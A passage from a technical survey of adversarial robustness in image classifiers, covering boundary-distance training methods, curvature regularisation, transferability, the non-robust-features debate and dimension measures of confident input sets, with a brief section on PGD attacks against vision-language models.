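They applied one step of PGD training to two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one naturally trained and one already partly robust. Some correctly classified images in the batch had a boundary closer than 8/255. The boundary moved towards 28.8% of these images in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the step had used them for training. The example from Ding and colleagues shows how this can happen to a single image. With a whole batch, a weight change that helps one image can also harm another.

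Their own method, DyART, minimises the ordinary loss plus a cost that depends directly on the boundary distance R:

h(R) = exp(−αR)/α for R below a cutoff, and 0 beyond it

The loss falls more steeply at small R, which is meant to prioritize the images closest to the boundary. To save time, DyART replaces the highest rival logit with a smooth combination of all the rival logits. The resulting "soft" boundary is never farther from the image than the real one, and finding it does not require a separate gradient for every class.

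In the naturally trained network, DyART reduced the share of images that the boundary approached from 29.2% to 15.3% among those closer than 4/255. The gain in robust accuracy was much smaller. Xu and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, including GAIRAT and MAIL, which give more weight to images that seem close to the boundary:

| Training | No attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
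|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.65% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 38.16% | 7.55% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 83.96% | 50.14% | 16.98% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

At 8/255, DyART beats PGD training by 1.5 points and TRADES by 0.4, and it is more accurate than TRADES on unaltered images. The gain may be modest partly because DyART gives points near the boundary only mildly more weight than points farther away. With the CIFAR-10 settings, α = 3 and a cutoff of 16/255, the slope of the cost function at the cutoff is 83% of its slope at the boundary, if R uses the same pixel scale as the cutoff.

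MMA training does 9 points worse than PGD training here, although the two were about equal in the tests of Ding and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from a stronger baseline. Xu and colleagues averaged the weights and stopped training early, and their PGD-trained network scored 53.20% under AutoAttack, while the one trained by Ding and colleagues scored 46.47% under PGD. But MMA also scored lower than it had in the tests of Ding and colleagues, so an objective based on boundary distance does not guarantee better results than a fixed perturbation budget.

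### Attacking only some of the images

Distance to the boundary can also be used to reduce computation. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, perturb only a quarter of the images in each batch. They sample these with probability inversely proportional to the size of the logit margin, and also train on all the unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, this gave 40.25% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 38.02% when they perturbed every image and 30.23% when they chose a quarter without regard to the margin. Choosing images whose gradients agreed with the batch average gave 32.19%.

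The logit margin is an unreliable proxy for distance to the boundary, and earlier methods that used such proxies scored worse under AutoAttack. GAIRAT, which counts the PGD steps needed to change the answer, scored 15 points below plain PGD training in the comparison by Xu and colleagues. MAIL, which uses the logit margin, lowered the TRADES score by 4 points. Ye and colleagues report no AutoAttack figures. Their naturally trained network kept 11.55% accuracy under PGD, which is unusually high and suggests that the attack may have been weak. They also describe the savings in training time as nearly a factor of two, but the time fell by 22%, from 256 minutes to 199.

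### Reducing curvature

Adversarial training flattens the boundary, as Paiton and colleagues measured. If the flattening causes the robustness, a method that reduces curvature without training on adversarial examples should work too. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) tests this with a penalty called CURE. As *The Dark Side* (2022), a paper on machine learning for chip design, gives the formula, CURE adds this term to the loss:

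‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

Here z is a direction related to the gradient and h is a small distance. The penalty is zero if the gradient stays the same along z, and grows with the curvature of the loss.

A one-dimensional example shows how curvature shortens the distance to the boundary. Suppose an image becomes misclassified once its loss rises by 1, and the loss has slope 1 at the image. If the slope stays constant, the boundary is 1 away. If the slope increases by 4 per unit of distance, the loss rises by r + 2r² over a distance r, and the boundary is only 0.5 away.

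CURE significantly improved robustness, to a level comparable with adversarial training. The 2018 paper calls this surprising given the linear explanation of adversarial examples, because CURE makes the network more linear. The two ideas are compatible because low curvature helps only if the slope is also small compared with the logit margin. In the example, lower curvature doubles the distance, but a steeper initial slope would shorten it again. A linear classifier has no curvature at all, yet FGSM fooled logistic regression on 99% of MNIST digits in experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues.

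You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, limit the change in the logits instead. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and its curvature with respect to them is never more than 1/2. If Δ is the change that a perturbation makes to the logits, the loss on the perturbed image is therefore at most

L(f(x)) + Δ · ∇_f L(f(x)) + ¼‖Δ‖₂²

You and Lee train on this bound instead of the adversarial loss. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 2 and the other class has a logit of 0, and a perturbation changes them to 0.5 and 1. The true loss rises from 0.13 to 0.97, while the bound is 1.24. The bound's first term rewards accuracy on the original image, and the second penalises logit changes that raise the loss. The third penalises every logit change, including those that don't raise the loss on this image. For a given logit margin, the boundary is farther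 from the image if the network's logits change more slowly with the input.

They report these results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255:

| Training | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.53% | 48.33% |
| PGD with the bound | 80.24% | 49.91% |
| PGD, moving from the bound to the usual loss | 82.78% | 49.02% |
| FGSM from a random start | 84.32% | 43.34% |
| FGSM from a random start, with the bound | 71.13% | 38.48% |

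The bound also lowered the largest curvature of the loss around test images. But it made models trained with FGSM from a random start perform worse on both attacked and clean images. You and Lee suggest that the bound then smooths the loss around poorly chosen perturbations. It limits the loss only at the perturbation the attack supplies, so it cannot make up for an attack that misses the most harmful perturbations.

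### Too much distance in one direction

Adversarial training can also push the boundary farther than necessary. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) describes this as excessive margin along adversarial directions. If the boundary moves far from one image, it may pass natural images of another class, which the network then misclassifies. The paper finds more such cases as the training budget grows and suggests they may explain the loss of natural accuracy.

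Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli proposed helper-based adversarial training (HAT) as a remedy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes HAT as adding a third term to the TRADES loss. This term doubles each image's PGD perturbation to make a "helper" image, then trains the network on it with guidance from a network trained only on unaltered images. With a budget of 8/255, a helper image can be up to 16/255 from the original. The original TRADES terms push the boundary past the PGD example, while the helper term discourages it from moving past the helper image.

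Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, added helper examples to methods that prevent robust overfitting, a loss of robust accuracy when adversarial training continues for too long. The helpers raised accuracy on unaltered images without lowering robust accuracy. At least part of the usual drop in accuracy on unaltered images therefore comes from where training happens to put the boundary.

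### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

In some artificial problems, making a classifier robust necessarily makes it less accurate on natural inputs. Zhang and colleagues construct one in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates between stripes of width ε. The perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so an attacker can always succeed. The best a classifier can do under attack is to always give the same answer, which is wrong half of the time with or without an attack.

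Tsipras and colleagues had earlier attributed the conflict to features that help predict the class but that an attacker can easily alter. In their example, one feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class 90% of the time. Each of 1,000 weaker features averages +0.1 or −0.1, depending on the class, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak features identifies the class 99.9% of the time, but an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can reverse all their averages, which reduces the accuracy to about 0.1%. Relying on the strong feature gives 90% accuracy with or without the attack. No classifier can do better under attack, because the attacker can also make the weak features uninformative.

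Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued in 2020 that this conflict need not arise for standard image datasets, because images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, or twice the attacker's budget. When images are this far apart, the boxes of half-width ε around images of different classes never overlap, so a boundary can run between them with no natural error and no boundary error. The stripes do not meet this condition because the classes touch. The 1,000 noisy features do not meet it either, because the same values can occur in both classes.

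The argument establishes that a suitable classifier exists, but a network may not be able to learn it from a limited number of images. The classes may also be closer together than the distances within a sample suggest. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) finds that when the data contain several kinds of feature, training a linear classifier can defend some directions without losing accuracy, while defending others reduces it.

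The experiments also suggest that the loss of natural accuracy depends on the task and the amount of data. In the MNIST tests of Zhang and colleagues, with ε = 0.1, increasing the weight on robustness raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered natural accuracy by less than 0.3 points. On CIFAR-10, the same range of settings lowered natural accuracy by 9.6 points. But Xu and colleagues improved both natural and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by adding images from a generative model. With the same network design, DyART's natural accuracy rose from 85.55% to 93.69% and its robust accuracy from 54.69% to 63.89%. Much of the apparent loss from robust training was therefore due to a shortage of training data.

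The extra images only reduced the boundary error from 30.9 to 29.8 points. Nearly all of the gain in robust accuracy came from fewer natural errors. Robust accuracy has continued to rise since then. The top CIFAR-10 network that Xie and colleagues attacked in 2024 reached 71.10% under AutoAttack, 27 points above the public network of Mądry and colleagues. Each of the remaining 28.9% of test images either was misclassified without an attack or had a decision boundary within the perturbation budget.

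## Comparisons between models

Separately trained networks often misclassify the same adversarial examples. This transfer is evidence about where their decision boundaries lie. Researchers also compare many networks to find geometric quantities that correlate with robust accuracy. Such a correlation can suggest what robust networks have in common, but it can't show what makes them robust.

### What transfer requires

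*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* notes that the 2021 paper's condition for transfer concerns only the second network, requiring the original image x and the altered image x′ to lie on different sides of one of that network's boundaries. Both networks then have a boundary that crosses the line between x and x′, so the two crossing points are at most the perturbation's length apart.

If an adversarial example made for network A also fools network B, B's boundary must lie somewhere along the perturbation. This is a weak constraint if the perturbation is long. Suppose A's boundary is 0.3 from the image along the attack direction. If the attack moves the image by 1, the example can fool B if B's boundary is anywhere up to 1 away in that direction. If the attack stops at 0.35, B's boundary must be within 0.35 for the example to fool B. FGSM and PGD usually move the image well past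 A's boundary, which helps their examples transfer. A failed transfer is even less informative, because B's boundary may be just as close in another direction.

### Shared directions

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular directions lead to a misclassification. If the boundary is flat and at an ℓ2 distance of r, a step of length ε reaches it only if the cosine between the step and the shortest path to the boundary is at least r/ε. The squared cosines between one vector and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most (ε/r)² of the directions can reach the boundary, or 25 if r is a fifth of ε.

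Their method finds as many directions as possible by spreading them evenly around the gradient. These directions don't require a curved boundary, unlike the 50 that Paiton and colleagues found.

On MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 5, an average of 44 directions fooled a fully connected network, and 25 of them also fooled a deeper one. Random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by these directions fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. With two convolutional networks, only about two of the 15 directions that fooled the first also fooled the second.

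The length of the perturbation may also affect transfer. Another attack by Tramèr and colleagues searched only the region around each digit where the network is exactly linear. It found adversarial examples for 93% of the digits, but only 17% of these transferred, compared with 95% for a single gradient step. They note that the restricted attack may find smaller perturbations, which could explain the difference.

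Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between the decision boundaries of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. They moved each image of a digit towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest digit of another class, or in a random direction. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the original image. In the adversarial direction, the neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second neural network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. When the second network had undergone an early form of adversarial training, the distance between the boundaries grew to 0.63. A step of about 2.3, less than half of the perturbation budget, would still typically cross both. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly damaged the gradients and hardly moved the boundary.

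### Transfer after PGD training

PGD training changes the boundary much more. Mądry and colleagues made seven-step PGD examples with ε = 8/255 on one wide CIFAR-10 network and tested them on another. These are the accuracies of the attacked networks:

| Source of the examples | Naturally trained target | PGD-trained target |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| The target itself | 4.1% | 50.0% |
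| A separate naturally trained network | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| A separate PGD-trained network | 79.7% | 64.2% |

Adversarial examples made on a naturally trained network lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 1.3 points, while examples made with the PGD-trained network's own gradients lowered it by 37.3 points. So for many images, the decision boundary was within the perturbation budget but in a different direction from the transferred perturbation.

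The reverse test, which gives the natural network examples made on the robust one, is more informative. The natural network's accuracy fell by only 15.5 points. If PGD training had only pushed the same boundary outwards, any example that crossed the robust network's boundary would also have crossed the natural network's. The natural network should therefore have misclassified at least the images that fooled the robust one, probably a bit more than a third of the test set. PGD training must therefore change the direction of the nearest boundary as well as its distance.

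The naturally trained network was less accurate on another network's adversarial examples than on its own. The difference was larger for FGSM, with 21.3% accuracy on the other network's examples and 32.7% on its own. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a sign of poor gradients, and here it appears in a network with no defence.

### Training on relabelled images

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the shared directions to the data. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class, and robust if it still does after an attacker changes each image to weaken the correlation. The 1,000 weak features in the example by Tsipras and colleagues are useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage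 networks from using such features, and networks trained on similar data should learn similar ones.

They tested this idea as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Take a training image, for example a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
3. Alter the image slightly until the network classifies it as a cat.
4. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog.
5. Repeat this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

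In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that every dog became a cat, for example. The tests covered CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
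| Altered images, labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the fixed-rule version, a network that relied on the visible animal would learn to label dogs as cats and would get almost every test image wrong. The actual network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also identifies real cats.

Ilyas and colleagues also made a dataset with the opposite purpose. They adjusted unrelated images until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to them as it had to the original training images. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with some robustness. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports the same results for both kinds of dataset.

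Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on fixed-rule data made with a ResNet-50. Designs that learned more from this data were also easier to fool with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs are a small sample, but we would expect this result if transfer depends on shared features.

### Why features bring the boundary close

The features account doesn't replace the geometric one. It offers a reason why training puts the boundary so close to the data.

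Suppose an image has two pixel values. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both are normally distributed and independent, the most accurate classifier uses F = x₁ + 20x₂. It is right 98.7% of the time, but its boundary is 0.25 from the class means in ℓ2. The nearest centroid classifier is right 85% of the time, and its boundary is 1.02 from the means.

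The accurate boundary is tilted by about 76° from the nearest centroid boundary. In the earlier example, the second pixel value contained no information, so the tilt had no effect on accuracy. Here the tilt increases accuracy considerably, so training can be expected to produce it.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse this kind of data and prove, for a slightly simplified problem, that ℓ2 adversarial training acts as if the variances were larger. It replaces a variance v by

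v/2 + c + √(cv + v²/4)

where c grows with the budget. With c = 0.1, the variance of the first value rises from 1 to 1.19 and that of the second from 0.01 to 0.137. The classifier then gives the second value much less weight. Its boundary moves to 0.67 from the means, and its accuracy falls to about 91%. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a related result about learning. On data with sparse robust features and dense non-robust ones, standard training mainly learns the non-robust features, and adversarial training suppresses them.

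Tramèr and colleagues showed that adversarial examples can fail to transfer between models that use different features. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to distinguish 3s from 7s, and over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then changed two central pixels so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Only the quadratic model could use the product of the two pixels. Both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbations that worked on one no longer worked on the other.

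The disagreement with other geometric accounts is therefore about why the boundary is close to the data. Better training might remove the problem if the cause is overfitting, but training for accuracy alone will keep the boundary close if the cause is that small patterns help to predict the class.

### Leakage and bugs

The relabelled images might also contain faint traces of robust features. When an attack pushes an image of a dog towards "cat", it may slightly strengthen visible cat features, and with random labels nothing else in the visible image would outweigh them. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the random-label data using only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10, so such traces explain some of the 63.3%, and a stronger classifier might find more. On the fixed-rule data it reached only 6.81%, below chance, so the fixed-rule experiment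 is the better evidence for non-robust features.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that do not transfer. The attack lowers this sum, where f is the network under attack, t is the target class, y is the correct class and the f_i are ten separately trained networks:

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(f_i, x′, y)

The first term makes f choose the wrong class, while the second keeps the other networks correct. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, giving each image the next class in the list. With ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

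| | PGD | Modified attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on f | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after relabelled training, correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after relabelled training, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on the modified examples learned the shifted labels, so it learned almost nothing about real images from the perturbations. Nearly every image is therefore within 8/255 of a decision boundary of the network f, in a direction where other networks rarely make the same mistake.

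Nakkiran also gives an artificial case where overfitting causes adversarial examples. Each image is either black or white, with pixel values centred on −1 or +1 and a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The best boundary withstands ℓ∞ changes of 0.9. When a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 could reverse its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

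In reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They argue that fixing the bugs would leave the examples that come from useful features in place. They also consider Nakkiran's result further evidence of a link between features and transfer, because the examples that did not transfer were also useless for training.

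Engstrom and colleagues add that networks trained on their fixed-rule data follow the perturbations more than the visible objects. In Nakkiran's results for ordinary PGD, this depends on the attack. Accuracy with the ℓ∞ budget was higher on the shifted labels, which indicate reliance on the visible objects, but with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 it was higher on the correct labels (33.2% against 27.3%).

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) treats the experiment as a special case of learning from a model's errors. A network can learn to classify correctly from a completely mislabelled training set even if the images are unaltered. Engstrom and colleagues answer that errors can also pass on useful features. If a model associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network trained on that label can learn a cue that helps it recognise real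 frogs.

The features may also depend on how a network learns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested them with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without class labels. Robust features worked nearly as well as natural images, but non-robust features were hardly usable. Adversarial examples also rarely transferred between learning methods. This weakens the claim that any model of the same data will have a boundary in the same directions, but it doesn't contradict the results for ordinary classifiers.

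### Overlapping features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples result from how networks store features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, and activating one feature slightly activates others. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5. The arithmetic resembles the linear explanation of FGSM, with internal features in place of pixels.

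One experiment used small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, apart from a dip when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. These networks have no classes and therefore no decision boundary, and the attack only increases the reconstruction error.

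Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in ResNet-18 classifiers. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time, and found that the activations of more robust networks were easier to reconstruct. They take this as a sign of less superposition. They could not change superposition directly in these classifiers, so they could not test whether reducing it would move the decision boundary.

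### The spread of confident inputs

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. They studied the set of inputs that a network assigns to a given class with over 90% probability. To sample this set, they started from random noise and raised the class probability by gradient ascent, clipping the pixels to the valid range, until the probability exceeded 90%. This is close to a targeted PGD attack on noise with no limit on the size of the change.

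They measure how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio:

(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

where the λ_j are the variances along the samples' principal axes. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4. A second measure estimates the dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, and tends to be too low when the dimension is high.

| Set of images, averaged or typical for one class | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
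|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | About 10 | About 20 |
| Confident inputs, naturally trained network | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Confident inputs, most robust networks | About 250 | About 150 |

The headline comparison of 3,060 dimensions with roughly 20 uses a different measure for each number. The participation ratio of the photographs is about 10, so the gap is even larger when both are compared on that measure. Across the 18 networks, both measures fell as robust accuracy rose, but even for the most robust networks the participation ratio was about 25 times that of the photographs.

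Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set spread over so many dimensions comes close to every possible image, including photographs of other classes. Samples from most of the networks looked like noise. Recognisable animals appeared only for the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. One example was deer, which had a ratio of 80 in a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%.

### The ellipsoid model

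To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues model the confident set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. They estimate the average squared distance from a random image as

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The second covers the distance by which a typical point lies outside it in the remaining directions.

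For D = 3,072 and a very small d, the formula gives about 512, close to the quoted value of about 500. For d = 3,072, Salvatore and colleagues quote about 50. They draw the radii evenly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3, and the formula then gives only 11. The formula is inaccurate here because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. The nearest point on an ellipsoid with these radii is about 52 away, which supports the quoted distance.

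Both values are too large to explain ordinary attacks. A change of 8/255 to every pixel value has a squared ℓ2 length of about 3. The model shows that higher dimension can greatly reduce the distance to the boundary, but not that it brings the boundary within the usual attack budget.

### What the correlation can show

The measured dimension depends heavily on the sampling method. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the natural network's figure of 3,060 mostly reflects the noise that gradient ascent started from. Gradient ascent needed to change the noise only slightly, so the samples kept its spread.

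This also affects the second piece of evidence. Salvatore and colleagues found that the distance from noise to the confident set grew as the set's dimension fell. The samples stay spread out if ascent moves the noise only a short way, but spread less if it has to move them far, towards patterns that the class has in common. The two results are therefore not independent tests of the theory.

In the strict geometric sense, every non-empty confident set has the full 3,072 dimensions, even in the most robust network. The class probability changes continuously with the image, so if one image is above 90%, all sufficiently similar valid images are too. The networks differ in how evenly the samples spread.

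The 90% threshold is also a problem because robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for standard networks. Reaching 90% may therefore take a much larger change in a robust network. Multiplying all the logits by a constant would change which images pass the threshold, and could change the measured dimension, without moving the decision boundary.

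Noise is also an unusual starting point for a theory about photographs, so Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement for the class "truck", starting from photographs of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter and correlated strongly with those from noise, which supports using noise to rank the networks. But gradient ascent doesn't minimize distance, and even the nearest image above 90% is farther away than the boundary.

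Nearly all 18 networks used some form of robust training, which could separately lower the dimension and move the boundary. Testing whether a lower dimension causes robustness would require reducing the dimension directly and checking whether robustness increases. A network can also be considerably robust without a low dimension for every class. The FGSM-trained network of Wong and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, yet its participation ratio was 3,016 for frogs and 1,397 even for dogs, its lowest class.

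### Vision-language models

PGD also works on models that give written answers to questions about images. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used it to alter the images given to two older open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. The attack lowered the accuracy of both. Llama answered fewer questions correctly on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially with larger perturbations. A model with fewer correct answers has fewer to lose, so the smaller drop doesn't establish that its decision boundary is farther from the images.

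The basic geometry also applies to short answers. For a yes-or-no question, the boundary is the set of images for which "yes" and "no" have equal scores. Longer answers involve a choice at every word, each with its own boundaries, and crossing one may change the wording but not the meaning. Fox and colleagues measured accuracy, which gives no information about the boundary's direction or curvature.

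The closest geometric evidence concerns CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text and supplies the image encoder for LLaVA-1.5. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images with a similarity of at least 0.6 to a prompt, about twice what photographs usually reach. The sampled images had a participation ratio above 135,000, out of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. A prompt of random letters gave almost the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". CLIP therefore gives high scores to images that look like noise, much as the naturally trained classifiers do. However, this measurement also depends on its starting points, and it does not locate the boundary near a photograph.
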